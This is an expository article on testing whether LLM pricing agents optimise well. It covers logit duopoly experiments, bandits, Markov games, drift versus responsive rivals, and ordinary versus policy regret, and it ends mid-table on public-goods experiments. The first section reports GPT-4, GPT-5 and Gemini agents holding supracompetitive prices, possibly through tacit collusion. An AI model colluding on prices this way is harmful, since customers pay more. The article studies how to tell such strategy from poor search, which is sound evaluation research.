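# Testing whether a language-model agent can optimise alone: stationary, drifting and strategic environments in evaluation

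## Why behaviour against rivals is hard to interpret

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, takes actions over many steps instead of answering one question. Firms have begun to use such agents for economic work, including pricing, bidding and purchasing. Most of this work is competitive, so researchers place agents in simulated markets with rivals and record how the agents behave. Some researchers first run a simpler check, called a competency test, in which they remove the rival or make it inert and test whether the agent can find the best action for one clear objective.

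Suppose two sellers each let an agent set their prices, tell it to maximise profit, and then see both agents settle well above the competitive level. The agents may have coordinated tacitly, each keeping its price high because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut. They may instead have searched too little to discover that a lower price earns more, or misunderstood the task, for instance by overlooking that the other seller's price affects their own sales. Customers pay the same in all three cases, and the price record may look the same too.

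### The agent

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) introduced the set-up that much of this work follows. A run lasts 300 periods. In each period the agent receives a prompt with its objective (maximise the user's profit in the long run), the cost of producing a unit, a ceiling above which no customer would buy, and a record of the last 100 periods. The record lists the agent's own prices, sales and profits, along with the competitor's prices. The agent writes out its reasoning and sets a price, and the simulator calculates how much each firm sells. The agent isn't given the demand function, so it has to experiment with prices and learn from the resulting sales and profits. The prompt contains no suggestion to collude or avoid price wars, and the two agents can communicate only through their prices.

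A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the agent keeps two text files, one for plans and one for insights, which it rewrites every period and reads in the next. With no competitor in the market, GPT-4 settled on the best price in all 12 runs when the files were left intact, but in only 6 of 12 when the experimenters erased both files between periods. An agent can therefore price badly because of the software around the model, even if the model is capable of pricing well.

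*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) provides the same kinds of information through tools, which are functions the model can call. Some tools return past data or read and write notes, and one sets the price, which ends the period and clears the conversation. The environments are deliberately artificial, which lets the evaluator calculate the optimum. By contrast, Vending-Bench, a more lifelike simulation of a vending-machine business, has no defined upper limit on its score, so it is hard to tell how far a good result falls short of the best one.

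### The two-firm game

Both of those papers use a market that Calvano and co-authors had used in 2020 to study Q-learning, an older trial-and-error algorithm. Two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same moment. If they charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = \beta\,\frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a_1-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a_2-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

units and earns a profit of $(p_i - c)\,q_i$. Economists call this logit demand. The fraction is the share of potential customers who choose firm $i$.

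The market scale $\beta$ is 100, so one can think of a hundred potential customers. The quality $a_i$ is 2 for both firms; a higher value would win more customers at any given price. The outside option $a_0$ is 0 and stands for the appeal of buying from neither firm. Each unit costs $c = 1$ to make. The differentiation parameter $\mu$, set at 0.25, governs how different the two products seem to customers, and it does most of the work in the game. The ratio of the two firms' sales is $e$ raised to the price gap divided by $\mu$, so a firm that charges 0.25 less than its competitor sells about 2.7 times as much. With a smaller $\mu$ the products would be near-copies and the same gap would take almost the whole market. (The experimenters also multiply all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, in case a model is sensitive to units, and divide the factor out again afterwards.)

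A firm's best response is the price that earns it the most, given what the other firm charges. For this demand function, the best markup over cost is $\mu/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the firm's own share of the hundred customers. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of prices that are best responses to each other, so neither firm gains by changing its price alone. Here, both firms charge about 1.47 in equilibrium. Each then serves 47 customers, so the formula gives a markup of 0.25/0.53, or about 0.47, which matches that price.

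A single owner of both firms would price differently, because it keeps the customers who leave one product for the other. Its best markup is 0.25 divided by the share of customers who buy nothing, which gives a price of about 1.92. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer report profits of 22.29 and 33.75 per firm at these two reference points. The remaining rows of the table follow from the formula.

| Prices | Units sold | Profit |
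|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (Nash price) | 47.1 each | 22.3 each |
| Both charge 1.92 (joint-profit price) | 36.5 each | 33.75 each |
| One cuts to 1.66, the other stays at 1.92 | 62.2 and 21.7 | 41.2 and 20.1 |
| One raises to 1.92, the other stays at 1.47 | 12.8 and 77.8 | 11.8 and 36.8 |
| Both charge 3.00 | 1.8 each | 3.5 each |

In the third row, the competitor charges 1.92 and the best response is to undercut it at 1.66, which raises profit from 33.75 to 41.2 as long as the competitor keeps its price there. If the firms then take turns best-responding, the price falls to 1.55, 1.51 and 1.49, approaching 1.47. A firm that looks only one period ahead therefore has no reason to hold a high price, and the fourth row shows that a firm that raises its price alone loses almost half its profit.

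Repeated play can make a price cut unprofitable. The cut gains 7.4 in the period in which it surprises the competitor. If the competitor responds by dropping to the Nash price and both firms stay there, the firm that cut first earns 11.5 less in each later period than it did before the cut. A firm that expects this response and cares enough about future profits does better to keep its price at 1.92. This is the logic of tacit coordination, which doesn't require the firms to communicate.

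Researchers call any price above the Nash price supracompetitive, regardless of how the firms reached it. In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, Hartline (2026) argues that very simple strategies can sustain high prices in an equilibrium of a repeated pricing game, and classes that outcome as non-competitive but not as collusion.

### Three routes to a high price

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents play this game in 21 markets with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated the importance of profit, and the other pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. The agents priced above the Nash level with both prompts, and higher with the first, sometimes above 1.92. In February 2026 they repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 and found an average price of 1.79 and an average profit of 27.2. Two firms that both held 1.79 throughout would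 have earned about 32.5 each, so prices must have been uneven, unsteady or too high for a fair amount of the play.

The case for coordination rests partly on how the agents reacted to each other. In the GPT-4 runs, when a competitor's previous price was one unit higher, an agent's price tended to be about 0.10 higher under the first prompt and 0.02 higher under the second. Retaliation would produce this pattern, but so would an agent simply copying its competitor. The experimenters got better evidence by rewinding runs and replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, which shows that text about price wars can cause higher prices. However, the increase was only roughly a twentieth of the markup at the joint-profit price, and only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the agents' own plans mentioned price wars.

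Copying of this sort occurs in practice. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran a four-firm version of the market using the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning turned down as far as possible. The Nash price was 1.33, and the price that maximises joint profit was 2.05. In 14 of 20 markets run entirely by GPT-5 nano, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2 and never settled. The agents' plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near the other firms' prices, so prices followed whichever firm had moved last. Prices in these markets were above the fully collusive level, yet average profits were lower than under competition.

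Most of Lee's Gemini markets reached near-monopoly profits, but 4 of 20 stayed at 3.00, the price every Gemini agent posted in the first period. Each firm in those four markets earned less than half of what it would have earned at the Nash price. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. An evaluator who read the notes and looked at the price would see all the outward signs of a cartel, even though each firm could have earned far more by trying slightly lower prices.

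Those failures show up in the profits. A failure to search is much harder to spot when it ends at a profitable price. The clearest cases come from older algorithms. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) reviews Q-learning programs with no memory of past prices. Such programs cannot punish a price cut because they have no record of it, yet two of them can end up with high prices. Earlier work traced this to three conditions: the programs rarely explore, they revise their estimate only for the price they just charged, and they often happen to make the same choice. The paper adds a fourth condition, that both programs update at the same time. When the two updated at independent moments, the effect disappeared. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) reports similar results for firms that run independent pricing experiments with textbook methods,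 and finds that more trial and error can sometimes make collusive-looking outcomes less likely.

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) show in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* how misunderstanding the task can lead firms to price too high. Each firm in their model fits a demand curve to its own past prices and sales, leaves out its competitors' prices, and charges whatever the curve implies is best. If the firms' prices happen to rise together, each firm loses few customers because the alternatives have also become more expensive. Its fitted curve then understates how many customers a price rise would normally drive away. All the firms therefore price too high, which keeps their prices moving together and preserves the error.

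If all firms start by experimenting around the same average price, and that average is below the Nash price or above the joint-profit price, then in the limiting case prices end up at the joint-profit price. If the average is between the two, prices stay where they started. No firm threatens another or knows what the others charge. Each firm mistakenly applies a pricing rule that would be reasonable if it had no competitors.

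*Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which two firms learn demand by least squares and think only one period ahead. The firms have no way to collude, explicitly or implicitly, yet the market still goes through recurrent episodes of collusive prices. The paper concludes that an outsider who sees those prices cannot infer that a firm has learned to collude. These results don't prove that language models fail in the same ways as Q-learning or least squares, but they do mean that a high price, even a profitable and long-lasting one, is weak evidence of strategy.

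Prices can also depend on how the agent is connected to the market, not just on the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied this connection in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Agents that chose one price every period from raw histories, including the competitor's prices, could sustain high prices against copies of themselves. Agents that periodically issued a probability distribution over prices, based on a summary of past results, moved towards the competitive level.

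### Ability and tendency

In *EconEvals*, Fish and colleagues distinguish an agent's capabilities, meaning what it can do when the aim is clear and some answer is best, from its tendencies, meaning what it does when several answers are defensible. If a model is asked to choose, for a user, between $100 now and $110 in a year, neither choice is wrong, and the answer indicates how the model weighs the present against the future. If the model is also told that the user wants decisions consistent with an annual interest rate of 5 per cent, waiting becomes correct, and the same question tests a capability.

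When Fish and colleagues had reasoning models search for the best purchasing plan within a budget, the models differed a good deal in how many distinct plans they tried, but this number had no clear relationship to their scores. At least in that task, how much a model explored reflected its tendencies more than its skill.

When an agent sets prices against a competitor, its price reflects both how well it optimises and what it expects the competitor to do. An instruction to maximise long-run profit does not determine whether it should charge 1.47 or 1.92, because the better price depends on the other firm's next move, which the agent can only guess. A price of 3.00 is easier to judge, because both firms would earn more at either 1.47 or 1.92. A price of 1.79 could be a deliberate choice or the result of a poor search.

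When an agent has no competitors, an evaluator can calculate the single best price and compare it with what the agent charges. If the agent cannot find that price, there is little reason to interpret its behaviour in a duopoly as strategic. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer therefore require a model to perform well as a monopolist before using it in a market with several firms.

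## Stationary, drifting and responsive environments

An evaluator can calculate the best price for a lone seller because nobody else makes a choice. The best price can also be calculated in some markets with a competitor, and some markets without a competitor keep changing. Distinguishing these cases requires a few definitions from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from the rewards of their actions, and game theory, the study of decisions that affect one another.

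### Decisions with and without other players

The simplest model is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. In each round, an agent picks one of several actions and receives a reward drawn from that action's fixed probability distribution. It doesn't see what rewards the other actions would have given. Suppose a drinks stall can charge 1, 2 or 3 dollars a cup, and these prices earn 30, 50 and 40 dollars a day on average. The owner doesn't know the averages, and daily takings vary by chance. Charging 1 or 3 dollars earns less on average than charging 2, but an owner who never tries those prices cannot know that 2 dollars is best.

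*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes UCB1, a standard algorithm for this problem. UCB1 adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ to each action's average reward so far and picks the action with the highest total. Here $t$ is the number of rounds played and $n$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried that action. The bonus is large for rarely tried actions, so the algorithm keeps returning to them until the evidence against them is strong.

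In a Markov decision process, unlike in a bandit, the agent's current choice can affect its later options. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. Both functions stay the same over time, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

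Suppose that customers decide whether to visit the stall on the strength of yesterday's price:

| Today | Price charged | Profit today | Tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | Low | 30 | Busy |
| Busy | High | 50 | Quiet |
| Quiet | Low | 0 | Busy |
| Quiet | High | 10 | Quiet |

The high price earns more on either kind of day, but an owner who always charges it soon earns only 10 a day, compared with 30 from always charging the low price. A single high-priced day, followed by a low-priced day to win the customers back, earns 50 in total, while two low-priced days earn 60. The low price is best for any owner who values a dollar tomorrow at more than two thirds of a dollar today. A short-term gain brings a later penalty even though the stall has no competitor.

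A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, has several players. Each has its own actions and reward function, and the rewards and the next state depend on what all the players do. If a second stall opens across the road, tomorrow's crowd depends on both stalls' prices. A Markov game with only one player is a Markov decision process, and one with only one state is an ordinary payoff table.

Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use the game of matching pennies to show how other players change the problem. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a dollar if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. The first player does better with heads against an opponent who shows heads more than half the time, and with tails against one who shows heads less than half the time, so no strategy is best against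 every opponent. By contrast, Littman (1994) notes in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that every decision process has at least one best policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

### Turning a game into a decision process

If an evaluator fixes the other players' behaviour, the game becomes a decision process for the remaining player. Let $a$ be that player's action and $b$ the combined action of the others. The game has a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a,b)$ and gives the remaining player a reward $R(s,a,b)$. Suppose the others choose $b$ in state $s$ with fixed probability $\pi(b\mid s)$.

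The others choose at the same moment as the remaining player, so their choice doesn't depend on $a$. They pick a particular $b$ with probability $\pi(b\mid s)$, and the game then moves to $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a,b)$. The probability of both events is the product of the two. Different values of $b$ can lead to the same $s'$, so the total probability of reaching it is the sum of these products. The expected reward is an average with the same weights:

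$$\hat T(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b),\qquad \hat R(s,a)=\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,R(s,a,b)$$

The others' action no longer appears on the left-hand side. Neither function depends on the round number or on how the player reached $s$, so together they define a Markov decision process. If the original game has only one state, they define a bandit.

If the competitor in the previous section's pricing duopoly tosses a coin each period to choose between 1.47 and 1.92, an agent that charges 1.92 earns either 11.8 or 33.75, an average of about 22.8. Charging 1.47 earns about 29.5 on average. The best price is roughly 1.59, with an average profit of 30.7. The agent doesn't have to consider retaliation, because its past prices don't affect the coin toss. But its profit is noisy, at 21 in some periods and 40 in others when it charges 1.59, so it needs many periods to see which price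 is best.

The best policy in the reduced problem is best only against the rival that the evaluator fixed. Littman showed this with a simple soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He trained a Q-learning program for a million steps against an opponent that moved at random, and it then won 99.4 per cent of its games against that opponent. It won only 26 per cent against a simple hand-written program and none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it.

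Part of this collapse comes from the algorithm. Q-learning finds policies that always make the same move in the same position, and in this game every such attack has a perfect defence. Littman's own algorithm, minimax-Q, plans for a worst-case opponent and can choose its moves at random. After training against the same random opponent, it won 35 per cent of games against its own challenger.

### Rivals with memory and rivals that learn

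The derivation requires the others' choice to depend only on the current state, and a rival with a memory seems to violate this. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for repeated play, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The payoff table is the same in every round, so the game has a single state, but tit-for-tat's choice in that state depends on what the other player did in the previous round.

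The solution is to include the tested player's previous move in the state. Tit-for-tat's next move then depends only on the state, and the averaging works as before. The resulting decision process is the same as the drinks stall's, except that all profits are divided by ten. Cooperating corresponds to the low price and defecting to the high one, and the stall is busy when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate. Any policy that solves one problem therefore solves both. If a language model handles them differently, the cause must be the words and data that describe them.

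Enlarging the state works for any rival with a limited memory, but the number of states grows exponentially with the length of that memory, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. If a firm can charge ten different prices and its competitor reacts to the last three of them, the firm faces 1,000 possible states. With a memory of six periods there are a million, far more than an agent could visit in a run of 300 periods.

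A rival that learns causes a deeper problem, because its policy changes from round to round. The averaged functions $\hat T$ and $\hat R$ then change too, and the guarantees for single-agent algorithms no longer hold. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe the best response as a moving target. *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002) proposes a partial remedy, in which a program learns quickly when it is losing and cautiously when it is winning. Bowling and Veloso proved that learning converges when such programs play each other, but only for a restricted class of repeated games.

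The line between memory and learning is not sharp. A Q-learning rival updates a table of estimates by a fixed rule, so the environment would again be a decision process if the state included the whole table (and the clock, if the rival explores less over time). But the tested agent cannot see that table. For a language-model rival like the GPT-4 agents in the previous section, the state would have to include 100 periods of market data and the text of the rival's own notes. The model's weights stay fixed, so its policy is formally fixed too, but nobody could calculate the best response to it.

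An evaluator who wants a known right answer therefore needs an opponent with little or no memory. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had language models play repeated games against a fixed opponent that could read only the current round. Each of the opponent's moves was then an independent draw from the same distribution, as the reduction requires.

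### Drift and response

Researchers use "non-stationary" for two kinds of change. Customers may become less sensitive to price each month, whatever a firm does. Or a competitor may lower its price because the firm did. In either case, a price that worked last month works less well now. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes passive non-stationarity, which occurs regardless of the agent's actions, from active non-stationarity, which the agent may affect.

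The distinction becomes exact if the state includes everything that changes. Let $z$ be the condition of the market. If the probability of its next value depends only on $z$ and perhaps the date, the environment drifts. If that probability also depends on the agent's action, the environment is responsive, because the agent helps to bring about the conditions it will face. A drifting environment can become stationary under this description. Seasonal demand, for example, follows a fixed rule once the state includes the month, although the agent still has no influence over the seasons.

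An environment can be active without containing a rival. The drinks stall's customers reacted to its price without having a strategy. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* gives another example, in which an agent's actions take effect only after a delay. The results of its current action depend on earlier actions that are still pending, so the environment seems to change if the agent ignores them. In competition, a responsive rival is another decision-maker whose later actions depend on what the agent did.

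In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster makes a similar distinction about evolution. The climate can alter which organisms survive without being affected by them, whereas other species evolve in response. He excludes climatic changes that organisms produced, such as the way the atmosphere changed after plants evolved. Elster treats an externally changing environment as the most complex case, more complex than a strategic one. Species that adapt to one another may reach an equilibrium, but a population under constant outside change never can. An agent that copes well with rivals could therefore still handle drift badly.

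The literature uses "non-stationary" for both drift and change caused by other agents. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues use it for change that other agents cause, and they exclude environments with no other active agents. In *EconEvals*, Fish and colleagues use it only for drift. Their pricing task has no competitor, and customers' price sensitivity follows a preset linear or periodic pattern. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) study models that adapt through the text they read while their weights stay fixed. They count any change over time that affects which past evidence is still valid for choosing actions. A high score on a "non-stationary" benchmark is therefore evidence of skill against rivals only if the benchmark includes rivals.

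Real markets usually combine drift with responses to the agent's actions. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a mixed case in which an agent partly shapes what other agents learn but cannot control other changes in their behaviour. The review suggests that this case is the most representative of many real-world applications.

The two kinds of change require different methods. Under drift, old data go out of date, so a sensible learner gives them less weight. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this "forget". Against a responsive rival, recent data can also mislead, because they partly reflect how the rival reacted to the agent's actions. Giving older data less weight isn't enough to learn how the rival would have reacted to different actions.

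Mammadli and colleagues found some evidence that discounting or discarding old results is not enough to cope with opponents that adapt. They built programs that choose which of ten language models should play each round of a game. Against fixed opponents, the program with the best balance of game results and running costs was plain Thompson sampling, a bandit method that picks each model with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. Against opponents that adapted, versions of Thompson sampling that discounted or discarded old results did no better than the plain one, and neither did a bandit method designed for hostile environments. Each of these matches was a single run of 300 rounds, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest advantage.

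### Regret and policy regret

Regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned from the best alternative. If the stall owner in the bandit example spends ten days at 1 dollar and ten days at 3 dollars before settling on 2, the expected regret is 10 × 20 + 10 × 10 = 300 dollars. Researchers usually count an algorithm as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, since its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero. The best single action is a poor benchmark in a drifting environment, so Run and Ding recommend dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best action at each moment.

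Against a rival, it is less clear what an alternative would have earned, because the rival might have acted differently. Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the agent's reward in round $t$ after the whole sequence of its actions so far. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, set out two measures, which for an agent that doesn't randomise are

$$\text{ordinary regret}=\max_a\sum_t u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)-\sum_t u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

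$$\text{policy regret}=\max_a\sum_t u_t(a,\dots,a)-\sum_t u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

Ordinary regret, also called external regret, measures how much better the agent would have done with a different action if the rival's moves had stayed the same. Policy regret makes the comparison by replaying the entire game with the alternative, so the rival's moves can change too. The two are equal if the environment does not react to the agent, as with the weather, but can differ if it does, as with other traders in a stock market.

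In 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 5 in the first round, while tit-for-tat is still cooperating, and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. If tit-for-tat's moves were held fixed, a player who always cooperated would have earned 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Defecting was the better of the two fixed actions, so the defector's ordinary regret is zero. But tit-for-tat would have cooperated in every round with a player who always cooperated, and that player would have earned 300.

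| Play against tit-for-tat | Total earned | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The cooperator's ordinary regret is 200 because defecting against 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500. No player could earn 500 against tit-for-tat, which stops cooperating after the first defection. Scoring the two players by ordinary regret would give the defector a perfect mark and the cooperator a poor one, even though the cooperator earned almost three times as much.

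Defecting pays 2 more than cooperating in a round where the rival cooperates, and 1 more where the rival defects. Each cooperative move therefore adds 1 or 2 to ordinary regret, regardless of how it affects the rival's later moves. A player can keep ordinary regret low only by defecting almost all the time, which yields little more than 1 a round against tit-for-tat. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved that the same conflict arises in some other reacting environments, where any play that keeps one kind of regret growing slowly makes the other grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

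Pricing raises the same problem. Suppose the competitor always charges the best response to the agent's previous price. If the agent holds its price at 1.47, the competitor also charges 1.47, and the agent earns 22.3 a period. If the agent holds its price at 1.64, the competitor settles at about 1.55 and the agent earns 23.7, about the most it can get from any constant price. Yet the agent has almost no ordinary regret at 1.47 and more at 1.64, because a price of 1.50 would have earned 25.4 against a competitor charging 1.55. The agent could have earned that for only one period, before the competitor adjusted.

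Arora, Dekel and Tewari add that an algorithm could lower its ordinary regret without choosing good actions. If some action always provokes a response that makes every option in the next round equally bad, an algorithm can keep repeating that action. Its losses grow, but its regret stays small because no alternative would have done better against the same responses.

Policy regret also has limitations. The definition above compares the agent only with players who repeat one action, and other players sometimes do better. Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last earns 302, more than any player who repeats one action. More seriously, an agent can have high policy regret because of bad luck. Arora, Dekel and Tewari imagine a rival that picks one possible opening move and punishes the agent in every later round if the agent makes it. An agent that doesn't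 know which move to avoid may make it while exploring, and can then never recover. They use this example to prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against rivals with unlimited memory.

Low policy regret is achievable if the rival's memory is limited. The algorithm has to repeat each action for a block of rounds longer than the rival's memory and judge the action by its average result over the block. The first few rounds of a block still reflect the rival's reaction to the previous action, but the later ones reflect its reaction to the current one. This slows learning. In the standard bandit, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds $T$, while the guarantee for policy regret grows with $T^{2/3}$. For a pricing agent, one period's profit is therefore a poor test of a price cut if the competitor needs several periods to respond.

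Ordinary regret is also much easier to measure than policy regret, because an evaluator who knows the payoffs can calculate it from a single run. To calculate policy regret, the evaluator needs either the rival's exact rule or new runs in which the rival faces different actions. If the rival is a language model, its responses vary from one run to the next, so a reliable estimate requires many runs.

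Ordinary regret, the easier measure, is sometimes enough. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues showed that two players with low ordinary regret will also have low policy regret if their algorithms are stable, meaning that their choices would change only slightly if the opponent had made a few different moves. Many standard learning algorithms are stable in this sense, but tit-for-tat is not, because a single defection by the opponent reverses its next move.

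### Borderline cases

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues classify tit-for-tat as a stationary strategy because its rule depends on past moves and not on time. It is also responsive, because its next move depends on the agent's last one. The phrase "fixed opponent" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean a frozen rival, which repeats one action whatever happens, or a scripted rival, which follows a fixed rule that may include punishment. The evaluator can calculate the best play against either, but only a frozen rival removes the need to consider how the other side will react.

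Suppose a competitor lowers its price from 1.92 to 1.47 over 100 periods on a preset schedule. The agent can see the competitor's prices, but the environment is only drifting, because nothing the agent does can change the schedule. The agent's best price falls from 1.66 at the start to about 1.57 when the competitor reaches 1.70, and to 1.47 at the end. Ordinary and policy regret are equal because the schedule is fixed.

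The agent may find this hard to recognise, because the competitor's cuts look like retaliation if the agent has been cutting its own price over the same periods. To tell the difference, it would have to raise and lower its price at irregular intervals and check whether the competitor ever deviates from its path. An agent that avoids undercutting to prevent a price war would lose money in this market, though the same caution might be profitable against a competitor that does retaliate.

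In a very large market, by contrast, every firm may react to the others, but none has much influence. In the duopoly, a firm that cuts its price by 0.10 from the Nash price takes almost a fifth of its competitor's customers and lowers the competitor's best price by about 0.04. With 100 such firms in equilibrium, the same cut takes about 0.5% of each competitor's customers and lowers their best prices by roughly 0.00001. A single firm can then treat changes in market prices as drift, because its own actions have no noticeable effect on them.

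That conclusion assumes that the other firms respond to their own profits. If 100 firms merely stayed close to one another's prices, as Lee's GPT-5 nano agents did, a price change by one firm could spread through the whole market. To judge whether an agent influences its rivals, an evaluator therefore needs to know both how many firms there are and how strongly they react to each other's prices.

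## Ways to take the rival out of a game

An evaluator can make the best price in a market calculable by removing the competitor, fixing its price, or giving it a script to follow. The best price differs among the three cases, as do the skills an agent needs to find it.

### The best price in each version

If a firm in the pricing duopoly raises its price slightly, it earns a little more from every customer who stays and loses its whole markup on every customer who leaves. At the best price, the total gain equals the total loss.

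To find how many customers leave, write the firm's share of the hundred customers as

$$s=\frac{N}{N+K},\qquad N=e^{(2-p)/0.25}$$

Here $N$ is the appeal of the firm's product at price $p$, and $K$ is the combined appeal of everything else. Buying nothing adds 1 to $K$, and a competitor that charges $r$ adds $e^{(2-r)/0.25}$. As long as the competitor's price stays put, $K$ is a constant. A small price rise $\Delta$ then lowers the share by $s(1-s)\Delta/0.25$. Per potential customer, the firm gains $s\Delta$ from those who stay and loses $(p-1)\,s(1-s)\Delta/0.25$ on those who leave. Setting the two equal and cancelling $s\Delta$ gives

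$$(p-1)(1-s)=0.25$$

This condition is a rearrangement of the best-response formula from the first section. The left-hand side is zero when the price equals the cost and rises with the price, so exactly one price satisfies the condition. The figures below are calculations from this condition, not experimental results.

If the competitor's price goes to infinity, nobody buys from it and $K$ is 1. The firm's best price is then about 1.80, at which 68.8 customers buy and the firm earns 55.2. Freezing the competitor at 1.47 makes $K$ 9.2, and freezing it at 1.92 makes $K$ 2.3. The best prices in these two cases are the best responses from the first section, 1.47 and about 1.66 respectively. The table gives the profit from each of these prices in each version of the market.

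| Price the agent charges | No competitor | Competitor frozen at 1.47 | Competitor frozen at 1.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 42.2 | 22.3 | 36.8 |
| 1.66 | 52.6 | 19.5 | 41.2 |
| 1.80 | 55.2 | 15.5 | 38.9 |

Each price is the best of the three in only one column. An agent that learned to charge 1.80 as the only seller and kept that price beside a competitor frozen at 1.47 would lose about 30 per cent of the profit it could have made. A lone seller that charges 1.66, however, still earns 95 per cent of the maximum, so its error is easier to detect by scoring the price than by scoring the profit.

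The solo price of 1.80 is lower than the joint-profit price of 1.92, although both are monopoly prices. The same rule ties the markup to the share of customers who buy nothing in both cases. At 1.80, 31 per cent of customers buy nothing when there is one product, but only 18 per cent do when there are two, because some people who don't want one will buy the other. The owner of both products can therefore raise prices further before losing too many customers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer attribute the gap to these spillovers in demand between the products.

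If two agents in a duopoly both charged the solo price, each would earn 32.7, and prices would lie almost three quarters of the way from the Nash price to the joint-profit price. An observer might suspect coordination, even though each agent had priced as if it were alone.

The competitor affects the agent's problem only through $K$, so an evaluator can reproduce the effect of a frozen competitor without including one. Raising the appeal of buying nothing, $a_0$, from 0 to about 0.56 gives a lone seller the same sales at every price as it would have beside a competitor frozen at 1.47. The evaluator could then give a model the same numerical problem with and without a competitor in the description. Any systematic difference in the model's performance would have to come from the words and data it reads.

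If the competitor is frozen at the Nash price, an agent can find the best price merely by copying it. Freezing the competitor at 1.92 distinguishes copying from optimising, because undercutting earns more than copying. The difference is larger at 3.00, where the best price is about 1.80, as it would be with no competitor. That price earns 54.9, while copying earns 3.5.

If the competitor responds, $K$ changes with the agent's price and the condition above no longer identifies the best price. Suppose the competitor charges 1.92 in the first period. If it keeps that price whatever the agent does, the agent should charge 1.66. If it copies the agent's previous price, the best price to hold is 1.92. If it plays its best response to the agent's previous price, the best price to hold is about 1.64, as the previous section calculated. The first period looks the same in all three markets, so the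 agent can't tell which price is best until it knows how the competitor reacts.

### What the agent still has to work out

With no competitor, the agent has to try different prices, track the results, and settle on the best price. The evaluator can also delete every mention of competitors from the prompt and the sales records, so the agent has no reason to think about anyone else's plans.

An agent may not be able to tell from the data that its competitor's price is frozen. A record of identical prices could come from a firm that never reacts or from one that reacts only when undercut. The agent can find out which only by cutting its own price, which it would avoid if it expected a price war. If it stays at 1.92 beside a competitor frozen at 1.92, it may have searched badly, or it may be avoiding retaliation that would never have come. Telling the agent that the competitor's price is fixed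 removes the second explanation, but it also makes the task less like a real market.

Against a script that reacts to it, the agent has to learn the script's rule and weigh immediate profit against the script's later response. These skills are closer to what it would need against a real competitor, but a good result may not carry over to scripts with other rules, as with Littman's soccer program. A script that changes its price only on preset dates tests how the agent handles drift.

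### Kindness and confusion in experiments with people

Experimental economists met a similar problem when people cooperated more than theory predicted. In a public-goods game, each member of a group divides some tokens between a private account and a group account. *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995) used groups of five that changed every round, and gave each person 60 tokens in each of ten rounds. A token in the private account paid its owner one cent. A token in the group account paid half a cent to each of the five members, so contributing it earned the group 2.5 cents but left the contributor half a cent worse off.

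A selfish player should therefore contribute nothing, whatever the others do. In most such experiments, people start by contributing about half their tokens. They may be kind, or they may not have realised that contributing loses them money.

Andreoni kept the human partners but changed the payments. In one condition he paid people by rank, from 95 cents for the highest earner in the group to 65 cents for the lowest. Contributing nothing was still the best choice, but the total payout was fixed, so the group could no longer gain by cooperating. In another condition people saw their rank but received ordinary payments, which separated the effect of knowing their rank from the effect of being paid by it. Each condition had 40 subjects.

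| Condition | Tokens contributed | Choices to contribute something |
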